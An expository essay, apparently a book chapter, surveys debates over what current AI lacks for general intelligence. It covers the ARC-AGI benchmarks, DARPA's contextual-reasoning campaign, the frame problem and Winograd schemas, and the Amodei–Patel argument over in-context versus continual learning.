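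*ARC-AGI-3* denies that perception is what holds models back. It cites a version of one game on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with software written by Duke University researchers. But the software let the model run programs on its record of the game, so it may have helped with perception as well as reasoning. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the software, which is why ARC Prize does not count scores from software made for its games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet later said that general settings available to all of a company's customers were acceptable.

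Counting actions addresses one of Chollet's complaints, because a system that wins by trying everything scores poorly. The count doesn't measure computation, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. ARC Prize reports the money spent separately. The count also leaves out experience gained before the game, so a company could still train a model on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize tries to limit the benefit by making the 110 private games unlike the 25 public ones.

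### Replacing a test once models pass it

An obvious complaint about this series is that no result can ever count as success. When models fail a test, its designers say the failure reveals something essential that AI lacks, but once models pass, the designers say it wasn't a test of AGI and produce a harder one.

Some of this is unfair to Chollet. Before o3's result, he and his colleagues had said repeatedly that passing ARC-AGI-1 would not amount to AGI, and they had begun work on ARC-AGI-2 three years earlier, in late 2021. He also changed his mind about what language-model systems could do. The complaint has more force against the way ARC Prize promoted the benchmark. In their 2024 report, Chollet and colleagues wrote that the benchmark sought to measure generalisation, "the essence of intelligence". If it did, a score of 87.5% was evidence that o3 had a good deal of this ability, and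 any weakness found in the puzzles afterwards had also been present when models were failing them.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In December 2024 Chollet gave a working criterion for recognising it, which is that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". On this view, each ARC-AGI benchmark is an attempt to collect such tasks, and the designers should replace it once its tasks are no longer hard for AI. The series would end when no new tasks of this kind could be created.

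Under this criterion, one clear example of an easy task that AI can't do is enough to show that AGI hasn't arrived. Showing that it has arrived is harder, because nobody can check every possible task, and designers may fail to find such an example only because they ran out of ideas or money. The verdict also depends on whether physical tasks count, as it does under other definitions. And a system that outperformed people at most paid work would meet OpenAI's definition, but it would fail this criterion if it couldn't do a few odd things that any child can do.

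The standard for calling a task "easy" may also be loosening. A typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle took people half a minute. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up its own game studio, tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, and accepted games that most of the testers might fail to finish. A whole game takes longer than one puzzle, so the times aren't directly comparable, but finding tasks that people do better than AI seems to be taking more work. The criterion would be easier to apply if ARC Prize fixed in advance how many ordinary people must succeed, how quickly, and how long its designers should search before giving up.

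The ARC-AGI series has tested some of its designers' predictions, though it has not settled the question of AGI. In December 2024 Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and the first scores were much lower. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, his team expected that an AI able to win a game would still need many more actions than a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this was wrong for the leading models by September 2026, when Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with OpenAI's method of preserving its reasoning. Once such a model works out how a game functions, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

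## DARPA's case for contextual reasoning as the missing ability

In September 2018, a year before Chollet published his measure of intelligence, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced "AI Next", an investment of more than $2 billion over several years in machines that can adapt to unfamiliar situations (DARPA, 2018). DARPA funds risky, long-term research for the American military and paid for much of the early work on AI. Its director, Steven Walker, said that machines "lack contextual reasoning capabilities" and that their training had to cover every eventuality, which was "ultimately impossible".

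The total included existing programmes, so not all of the money was new. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes Walker calling it a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" that would include all of the agency's AI investments. DARPA had more than 20 programmes trying to move AI towards contextual reasoning, and more than 60 others that applied AI in some way.

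### Three waves of AI

The campaign relied on a short history of AI that DARPA officials were already using in talks. John Launchbury, who ran the agency's Information Innovation Office, sets it out in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. He divides AI into three waves and compares them on four abilities: perceiving, learning, abstracting (taking knowledge found at one level and applying it at another) and reasoning.

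| Wave | How engineers build the system | Perceiving | Learning | Abstracting | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted knowledge | Experts write rules | Poor | None | None | Strong on narrow problems |
| Statistical learning | Engineers train a model on a lot of data | Strong | Strong | Little or none | Minimal |
| Contextual adaptation (expected) | The system builds models that explain what it observes | Strong | Strong, from few examples | Some | Strong |

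Launchbury's example of handcrafted knowledge is TurboTax, a program for filing tax returns. It applies rules from tax lawyers and accountants but can't learn new ones. Handcrafted systems did badly outdoors. In DARPA's 2004 desert race for self-driving vehicles, none of the entrants got further than eight miles, partly because their vision systems could not tell a shadow from a rock. A year later, after teams had turned to machine learning, five vehicles finished the course.

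Launchbury called the statistical systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". One system recognised a panda in a photograph, then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence after an engineer altered the picture in a way people couldn't see. Such systems also needed at least 50,000 examples to learn to read handwriting well. He expected third-wave systems to use explanatory models instead. A system with a model of how a hand draws each digit could learn from one or two examples, and a system that recognised a cat could give the cat's ears, paws and fur as reasons. *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides by Prabhakar from her time as DARPA's director, uses the same scale and lists "no contextual capability" among the limits of statistical learning.

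DARPA wanted these systems as partners for people and did not promise AGI. Walker spoke of turning computers "from specialized tools to partners in problem-solving", and Launchbury dismissed much of the talk about machines surpassing humanity as hype. The agency's deputy director, Peter Highnam, came closest to naming one missing ingredient when he told a Senate subcommittee that the "real breakthrough" would not come until machines acquired common sense (Highnam, 2019, *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*). A military assistant, for example, would need to know what each person already knew, because soldiers under stress would soon switch off a machine that kept stating the obvious. The claim that contextual reasoning will complete AGI also assumes that nothing else important is missing, which Highnam did not say.

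### What contextual reasoning includes

DARPA's announcements did not define contextual reasoning exactly, but the term covers at least three abilities, and a system could do any one of them well and still fail at the others. Suppose a hospital manager tells an assistant, "Get the generator over the bridge before it closes." The assistant has to use the situation to interpret the words, so that "it" means the bridge and "closes" means closes to traffic. It has to pick out relevant facts, such as the bridge's weight limit, and ignore irrelevant ones, such as its colour. It also has to adapt if the river floods and the bridge closes early, perhaps by finding another road or a smaller generator.

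The designers of a narrow program can decide most of what is relevant in advance. The designers of a chess program, for example, can leave out the weather because only the board matters. Nobody can do the same for a general system without knowing which situations it will face. Researchers therefore saw context as an obstacle to generality long before DARPA's campaign.

### The frame problem

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a problem for programs that use logic to work out the effects of their actions. Suppose a robot has recorded that a box is in the hall, the box is red, the lamp is on and the door is open. It also has a rule that pushing an object into a room puts the object in that room. The robot pushes the box into the kitchen.

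The robot can use the rule to prove that the box is now in the kitchen. It can't prove that the box is still red, the lamp is still on or the door is still open, because the rule doesn't cover colours, lamps or doors. A programmer could add a statement that pushing an object doesn't change its colour, and similar statements for everything else that each action leaves unchanged. But with 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, this could take nearly 100,000 extra statements, a difficulty known as the frame problem.

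The obvious remedy is to assume that everything stays the same unless a rule says otherwise. Logicians needed many years to make this work reliably, partly because actions have indirect effects. For example, moving the box also moves a cup on top of it, and turns off the lamp if the box catches the cord and pulls out the plug.

Philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, used the same name for a broader problem that this remedy doesn't solve. The robot has to know which side effects are worth checking. If it goes through every fact it knows to rule out the irrelevant ones, it will never push the box. People seem to notice the cord without first ruling out irrelevant facts such as the colour of the walls.

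### McCarthy's contexts and Cyc

McCarthy linked this kind of difficulty to generality. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), he noted that nobody knew how to build a database of commonsense facts that any program could use. One reason is that almost every statement is true only in some contexts, and a determined critic can usually think of one where it fails.

He responded by making contexts part of the logic. In his later notation, ist(c, p) means that statement p is true in context c. "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories but not in that of a Victorian census. Other rules specify when a program may carry a statement from one context to another. For example, a program might accept the stories' account of where London's railway stations are, but not of who lived in Baker Street.

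Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984, tried something similar on a large scale. Over decades, its staff entered millions of statements of everyday knowledge by hand and grouped them into "microtheories", sets of statements that share the same assumptions. One microtheory can contain the statement that vampires don't exist, while another, for fiction, contains the statement that Dracula is a vampire. This grouping prevents contradictions and reduces the number of statements a program has to search. But something still has to choose the right microtheories for each new situation, and one situation may need several. Moving a hospital's generator, for example, involves traffic, electricity and medicine.

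The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that a program could not pick out the relevant facts by following rules. Someone betting on a horse race normally considers the horse's age, its past results and its jockey. Occasionally, though, the deciding factor may be that the horse is allergic to a plant near the track or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A programmer could add a rule about allergies, but would then need another rule for when to apply it, and that rule would also depend on context. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and practised skills make some things stand out before they start to reason.

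The regress is a strong argument against writing rules of relevance by hand, and Cyc's long difficulties are consistent with it. The argument is weaker against systems that learn from examples, because they don't need a list of rules. Dreyfus recognised this and later discussed neural networks, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had similar bodies and needs.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

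In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test of whether machines could use commonsense knowledge to interpret language. It is made of pairs of sentences like these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

The machine has to say what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy in one sentence and the suitcase in the other, although only one word has changed. To a human reader, getting both right seems to require knowing that an object won't fit if it is too big or its container is too small. A crude method, such as always choosing the nearest noun, gets only one of the two right. The designers tried to exclude pairs that a machine could solve from the meanings of single words. For example, they rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]", since pills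 can't be pregnant.

The test presents one sentence from each pair, so guessing scores 50%. People scored 92% in one study. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts how quickly machines caught up. In a 2016 competition on similar pronoun problems, the best of six systems scored 58%. On the standard set of 273 sentences, Kocijan's team reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another group reached 90.1% that November. Both teams further trained a language model on problems of this type. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 88.3% without such training.

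Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom had helped create the challenge, concluded that they had been wrong to assume a machine must solve the sentences the way people do. They did not conclude that machines now had common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of them in 2011 that engineers would find clever brute-force methods for the test without solving the problem of understanding.

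Critics also found faults in the test itself. Simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences, including one in which a storm blows a tree through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. Elazar and colleagues (2021) blamed the high scores on lax marking, flaws in the data and leakage from the training text, and scores dropped sharply when they corrected for these. Marking each sentence separately can overstate a system's ability, because a system that gets 90% of the sentences right might get both sentences right in only 80% of the pairs.

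These faults probably don't account for the whole improvement. Word associations affected only 14% of the sentences, and the criticisms from Elazar and colleagues concerned systems trained specifically for the task, which GPT-3 was not. However, the sentences may have been in GPT-3's training data, since they had been online for years. A few hundred short sentences still can't represent all of common sense. Kocijan and colleagues point out that they contain almost nothing about farming, needlework or what one person believes about another's beliefs. But working out what a word refers to is part of contextual reasoning, and anyone who now uses a language model to translate or summarise a document relies on it.

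### Models and irrelevant details

A researcher can test whether a model selects what is relevant by adding an irrelevant detail to a problem and seeing whether the answer changes. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) uses a school problem about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. If the problem also mentioned that five of the eggs were slightly small, the answer would be the same, but a model might subtract five. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found that such clauses could lower accuracy by up to 65%. *BanglaMATH* (2025) gives examples of irrelevant details misleading Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on school problems in Bangla.

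Qu and Gomes looked for the source of these mistakes inside Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024. They copied the model's internal activity on one problem into its processing of another to see which copies changed the answer. The model appeared to strip away the details of the story, plan the operations, fill in the numbers and then calculate. The irrelevant clause mainly disrupted the planning stage, where the model decided what to calculate, rather than the arithmetic. Qu and Gomes eliminated about half of the failures by strengthening a small group of the model's components that worked against the wrong plan.

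Irrelevant information affects some newer models much less, at least in formal problems. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models logic puzzles with rules such as "if a food is perishable and served hot, it is not sour". The models had to classify a conclusion as true, false or unknown. The researchers then added up to 20 rules that mentioned some of the same things but could not affect the answer.

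| Model | Accuracy with no extra rules | Accuracy with 20 extra rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning setting | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | 68.1% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 50.4% |

GPT-5.4 lost less than two points when it could reason at length before answering, but more than 13 when it could not. This suggests that extra reasoning can provide much of the ability to select what is relevant, even if the model does this poorly at first.

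Everyday questions can be harder than formal ones because they may leave out the crucial fact. In early 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four told him to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), although he could not wash the car without taking it there. In the long online discussion that followed, people linked the mistake to the frame problem.

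*The Model Says Walk* (2026) compares the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive" at different distances. Six of the seven gave "walk" the higher probability for a car wash 100 metres away in every wording. Distance should matter for a trip to a coffee shop but not to a car wash, because the car has to be there. Yet in all seven models, distance affected the answer in much the same way for both trips. The need to bring the car made "drive" somewhat more likely at every distance, but it acted as one factor among several when it should have decided the answer.

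The wording of the prompt can also affect whether a model answers correctly. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials after a short prompt asking for structured reasoning. When two longer prompts included the same instructions, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,145 questions that each hide an impossibility, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon, among numbers that invite calculation. To pass, a model has to point out the impossibility and not go along with the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 12 models, at 54.8%, and eight others scored below 30%. The researchers kept rewriting questions to make them harder and selected those that a strong model failed, so the scores don't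 measure how often models make such mistakes in normal use. They do show that in the spring of 2026 it was still possible to find questions of this kind that leading models failed.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to apply it. Their evidence is a follow-up experiment on four models, using impossible tasks the models had previously gone along with. When the researchers pointed out the problem or asked about it without the misleading details, the models corrected themselves more than 90% of the time. But the experiment used only cases in which the model had already noticed the problem and helped anyway, so there was little doubt that it had the knowledge. It provides little evidence about the 31% of questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 carried out the task without objecting. A more useful result is that a short instruction to check first whether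 the task was possible substantially raised the scores of both models given it.

People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, even though they know the ark was Noah's. An occasional failure on a trick question is therefore weak evidence that a system has no common sense. The weakness matters more if it also affects ordinary work, where the system might fail to consider a patient's allergy or a bridge's weight limit.

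### How DARPA's forecast turned out

DARPA was right in 2018 that AI systems handled context badly, but largely wrong about what would improve them. Much of the progress in interpreting language came from larger networks and more text, which belong to the statistical wave. Walker was also too pessimistic about training, because the data did not have to cover every eventuality. A language model can interpret many sentences and situations that were not in its training data.

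Machine Common Sense, a DARPA programme that Highnam described, came close to the approach that worked. Part of it aimed to build a store of everyday knowledge by reading the web. Language models also learned much of their everyday knowledge from the web, but it is held in their weights, not in a separate store that anyone could inspect. The programme's other part tried to imitate how infants learn about objects, places and people, which has no obvious counterpart in how developers train language models.

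The explanatory models that Launchbury hoped for have only partly appeared. A current model can generate an explanation, such as that it recognised a cat by its ears and fur, but it generates this the same way as any other text, and the explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. The four stages that Qu and Gomes found are closer to what he wanted, since they suggest that training can produce orderly steps of reasoning that nobody designed. However, the researchers had to find these steps by experiment because they could not get them from the model's own explanations.

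DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* page now marks the programme as complete. AI systems have also become better at adapting to change, as the results on ARC-AGI-3 show, although learning a game within one context window is much easier than keeping up with a job for months. The three parts of contextual reasoning have progressed at different rates. Language models could resolve pronouns almost as well as people by the end of 2019, yet more than six years later widely used ones still overlooked the car in the car-wash question. Contextual reasoning therefore looks more like several abilities than a single missing one, and progress in one doesn't guarantee progress in the rest.

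## Whether learning within the context window is enough

Doing a job for months requires getting better at it. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued about whether language models can do this while their weights stay the same. Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do digital work through the same software people use. In the interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that pre-training and reinforcement learning, together with in-context learning, "may just be enough" to produce it. He was not sure, but he expected them to get most of the way.

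Patel's counterexample was his video editors. Over six months they learn what his audience likes, what he likes, and how to balance the two. He also has smaller jobs, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, that involve only text and ought to suit a language model. He rated models about seven out of ten at these jobs, but said he still hires people because he can't coach a model as he would an employee.

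Amodei answered that a capable enough system could read the earlier interviews, look at how people reacted online, study the history of edits, and question Patel and his staff. He stressed reliability in using a computer as the obstacle. He recalled that models' scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months.

In effect, Amodei would replace six months of experience with a lot of reading. That works if what the editor learned is on record. An edit history shows that Patel cut a passage but may not show why, and it leaves out any draft that nobody kept. Asking him helps, but people often can't state a preference until they see something that violates it.

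### The codebase as written memory

Amodei's best evidence came from programming. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer write code themselves, and he said that a model's lack of experience with the company's code was not one of their main complaints. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase is already a written memory. Amodei argued that this supported his view, because if a model can learn from reading the code what takes a new employee six months, then reading can replace learning on the job wherever the information exists in writing.

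Both are right about programming, so they disagree only about how many other jobs resemble it. Lawyers and doctors also keep detailed records, and employers could write down much more if a machine would read it. But programmers can also run their code to see whether it works, while an editor has no equivalent way to check whether a joke has gone on too long.

Patel also cited a trial in which experienced developers, working on code they knew well, felt faster with AI but were about 20% less productive. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence about later ones, but it is a reason to be wary of engineers' impressions, including those Amodei reported.

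Amodei's position is the closest serious version of the claim that AGI will follow once contextual reasoning matures. But DARPA used "contextual reasoning" to mean skill at working out what is relevant in a situation, whereas Amodei was talking about learning within the context window and relied on training for most of that skill. A longer window wouldn't help a model that overlooks the car in the car-wash question, because the question is only a sentence or two long. Amodei also didn't promise AGI by any of the definitions discussed so far, and he thought companies might solve lasting learning by other means within a year or two.

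### What GPT-3 did with examples

In-context learning became widely known through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, including Amodei, introduced GPT-3. Without changing the model's weights, they gave it each task with no examples, one example, or as many as would fit in its 2,048-token window, usually 10 to 100.

| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
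|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| Adding five-digit numbers | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |

Examples helped GPT-3 much more with three-digit sums than with trivia, as one would expect, since seeing other questions can't supply a fact the model lacks. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 was not recalling most of the answers. Examples did not help with some tasks, such as deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, where GPT-3 did no better than chance.

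The results don't show whether GPT-3 learned anything new about addition from the examples or only used them to recognize that the user wanted addition. Brown and colleagues left this question open, and much of the later research has been an attempt to answer it.

### How a model can learn without changing its weights

Language models learn from context partly by copying. They contain many attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier tokens. Suppose a story introduces a character called Zorvex Palin. One head labels each token with the token before it, so "Palin" carries the label "follows Zorvex". When "Zorvex" appears again, a second head finds the token with that label and makes "Palin" a more likely next word. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic named this second kind of head an induction head in 2021. The following year Catherine Olsson and colleagues, also at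 Anthropic, found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text.

For large models, the evidence was only a coincidence in timing. Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova (2024) then disabled the strongest induction heads, a small percentage of all heads, in two larger models. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, close to guessing. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025) found that heads that represent the task itself (such as "give the opposite") matter more than induction heads when a model learns a task from examples, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had started out as induction heads. Copying is therefore an important part of the mechanism, but not all of it.

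A second account holds that the model carries out something like training as it reads. Amodei told Patel about giving an early model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern. Suppose the sizes are 1 and 2, the prices are 3 and 6, and the rule to find is price = w × size. Gradient descent, the usual training method, might start with w = 0 and take one step:

w = step size × (3×1 + 6×2) = 0.2 × 15 = 3

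For a house of size 1.5, this predicts 4.5. An attention head can get the same number without storing w. It multiplies the new size by each old size, weights the old prices by the results, and multiplies their sum by the step size: 0.2 × (3×1×1.5 + 6×2×1.5) = 4.5. I chose the step size to suit the data.

 

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2022) proved that a simplified attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent on the examples in its context, and found that small models trained only on regression problems behave almost exactly as if they did this. The evidence for full language models is weaker. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues (2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in a LLaMA model and found that the two respond differently to the order of the examples.

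Sang Michael Xie and colleagues (2021) give a third account, in which the model mostly uses the examples to identify which of its existing skills to apply. The example "3 → 6" fits both doubling and adding three. A second example, "5 → 10", leaves only doubling. A model that reasons this way is doing Bayesian inference, which means revising the probability of each explanation as evidence arrives. It already knows how to double and learns nothing more about doubling from the examples.

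Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) supported this account by giving models examples with random labels, such as a glowing film review marked "negative". Accuracy hardly fell, so the models had not been learning much from the labels. But when Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) consistently reversed the labels, the largest models followed the reversed meanings, while smaller ones kept to the usual ones. Large models can therefore learn from the context even when it contradicts their training.

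How much a model can learn from its context matters for Patel's editor, because no training data contains Patel's tastes. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues (2024) later found that nearly all the benefit of such a book came from its translated sentences, not its explanations of grammar. If the same is true of other work, a model would learn more from examples of good edits than from a memo about Patel's tastes.

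*CL-bench* (Shihan Dou and colleagues, 2026), a harder test released in the same month as the interview, sets tasks that depend on expert-written material models could not have seen in training, such as the laws of an invented country. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. To solve a task, a model had to meet all of its criteria, of which there were about 17. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each criterion would solve only about 17% of the tasks. The result is therefore compatible with models learning most of what they read, though an employee who got one instruction in ten wrong would need a lot of checking.

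### Fitting a job into the window

Amodei said that a million tokens could hold days or weeks of human learning. If an office worker takes in 30,000 tokens of text a day, or roughly 22,000 words, six months of working days would need about 3.75 million tokens, and 500 days would need 15 million. These figures cover only text. A three-hour video interview would need about 3.2 million tokens at about 300 tokens per second, a rate Google has given for video in its Gemini models.

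Storing this much is expensive. To avoid repeating work, a model keeps a set of numbers, called keys and values, for each token it has read. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the usual storage per token is:

2 (key and value) × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

At that rate, 15 million tokens would need 4.9 terabytes, about 35 times as much as the model's weights. The store would become larger than the weights after about 430,000 tokens. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 processors has roughly 13 terabytes of fast memory, enough for two users with 15 million tokens each. Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for others, concludes from this growth that lasting knowledge has to move into the weights.

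Developers can shrink the store, so that conclusion is premature. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that compressing keys and values had made the store 93% smaller than in its previous model. Computation is a separate constraint. A standard model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so reading 15 million tokens takes about 225 times as many comparisons as reading one million.

Amodei called lengthening the context window an engineering problem. Patel objected that windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, then stayed in roughly the same range. This understates the progress, since Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens by early 2026. Patel's other objection, that models perform worse as the window fills, is better supported.

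### Accuracy on long inputs

In early tests of long context windows, a model had to find a sentence hidden in a long text, which it can do by matching words. *NoLiMa*, by Ali Modarressi and colleagues (2025), removed this shortcut. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden, and the question would be who has been to Dresden. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

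A model can perform worse on a longer input even when it finds the right passage. Yufeng Du and colleagues (2025) tested five models on mathematics, coding and question answering, using cases where the models could retrieve the relevant information perfectly. Performance fell by between 14% and 85% as the input grew, even when the added material was blank space.

Amodei suggested that models do worse on long inputs when developers have trained them on short ones. If so, training on longer inputs should help. Newer models have improved quickly. In one test, a model reads a long conversation containing eight nearly identical requests, such as requests for a poem about tapirs, and must reproduce the reply to a specified one. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% at 128,000 tokens but 26.3% at a million. Anthropic reported 18.5% at a million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September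 2025, and 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

These are the companies' own figures, but such a large gain in five months fits Amodei's view that the problem is an engineering one. However, reproducing the right poem is much easier than noticing from hundreds of old edits that Patel dislikes long introductions.

### Notes, retrieval and changes to the weights

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied to an earlier essay by Patel on the same theme in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He argued that the lack of continual learning would not hold AI back, and he expected enough scaling to produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Lambert considers existing systems to be AGI already, so for him the dispute is only about the pace of progress. *Prosaic Continual Learning* takes a similar view, that context and stored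 memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, but its training method is only an untested sketch.

A system can keep what it has learned in several places.

| Method | Where the information goes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The window itself | Nothing is left out | High cost, and lower accuracy on long inputs |
| Notes | A file that the model writes and rereads | People can read and correct it | A summary can lose what matters |
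| Retrieval | A database that the system searches | Cheap even for large records | The search has to find the right item |
| Weight updates | The network | Can change skills as well as facts | New learning can damage old |

Notes can improve a model's performance. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), Qizheng Zhang and colleagues had a model keep a list of lessons from its attempts at tasks in simulated phone apps, and its success rate rose from about 42% to 59% with no change to its weights. But performance can fall if a model rewrites all its notes at each step. In one of their tests, the notes shrank in a single step from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model had scored without notes. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by adding and editing separate entries.

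Retrieval reduces the problem of long inputs. Researchers at the database company Chroma (2025) asked 18 models questions about long chat histories, and the models did much better when given only the 300 or so relevant tokens than when given the full history of about 113,000. But the researchers had already picked out the relevant tokens. A real system must decide what to look up, the same difficulty Cyc faced in choosing its microtheories. A search for "introductions" may find a complaint about one, but no single record contains a writer's taste if it shows only across hundreds of edits.

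Changing the weights could capture such a taste, but it risks catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes how neural networks quickly and drastically forget old material when they learn something new. The same weights serve many purposes, so a change that helps with one can harm the others. According to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the usual remedies are to mix in old data, limit changes to important weights, or add new capacity for new skills.

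One of the clearest recent results comes from Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta (2025), who taught a small model new facts and then retested it on general questions it had previously answered well. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights. When they updated only the few memory slots most relevant to the new facts, the model learned the facts equally well and its score fell by only 11%. This is strong evidence that researchers can reduce forgetting, but learning a list of facts is very different from learning an editor's judgement.

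Google's Nested Learning method, introduced in late 2025, updates some parts of a network quickly and others slowly. Its test model, Hope, did better than standard models of similar size on language and reasoning benchmarks. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Hope had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google had not tested whether it could acquire new skills in real settings.

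Companies also have reasons not to change a model's weights. IBM's Gabe Goodhart points out that customers trust a model partly because it behaves consistently from day to day. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid for a model that kept learning. Notes avoid some of these problems because people can inspect or delete them, though a bad note can also change how a system behaves.

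### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks language models are the wrong starting point. Summarising the objection for Amodei, Patel said the models lack "a core human learning algorithm". He explained that a system that learned as people do wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom-built exercises to learn Excel.

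In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Sutton argues that an intelligent system tries to achieve a goal, predicts what will happen when it acts, and changes when the prediction turns out wrong. A language model has learned to predict what a person would say, which he considers different from predicting what the world will do. He argues that in an ordinary conversation the model gets no feedback on whether its reply was right, so it has nothing to learn from.

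Patel replied that models trained to solve mathematics problems do have a goal, and that they often notice a failing approach and try another. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of a step without discovering them in the world. He also said that language models will "not make any changes" when something unexpected happens. This is wrong as a description of behaviour, because the models that now win ARC-AGI-3 games do so by trying actions and revising their guesses about the rules within the context window. He is right that the change is temporary unless something saves it.

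When an interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026) raised in-context learning, Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." His colleague Khurram Javed gave a better reason to think this matters. People who lose the sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. A note saying "look at your feet" would not replace that practice. The example shows that some skills need deep changes in people, but not how many office jobs depend on such skills.

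Sutton and Javed also argue that the world is too big for anyone to put everything into a system in advance, so the system must learn the details of its own situation. Amodei could accept this and say that those details go in the context window. The two sides differ over whether a fixed network can make good enough use of them.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His remedy is to give each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change, and to keep trying out new random units in the network. Javed said that developers couldn't simply apply these methods to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from scratch. He and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop the approach, but they haven't yet shown that it works at the scale of today's leading models.

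Models train on trillions of tokens, but no person sees trillions of words. Amodei agreed that this is a puzzle but guessed that it doesn't matter. People start with a brain that evolution has shaped, whereas a model starts with random weights, so he placed pre-training somewhere between evolution and human learning. He placed in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

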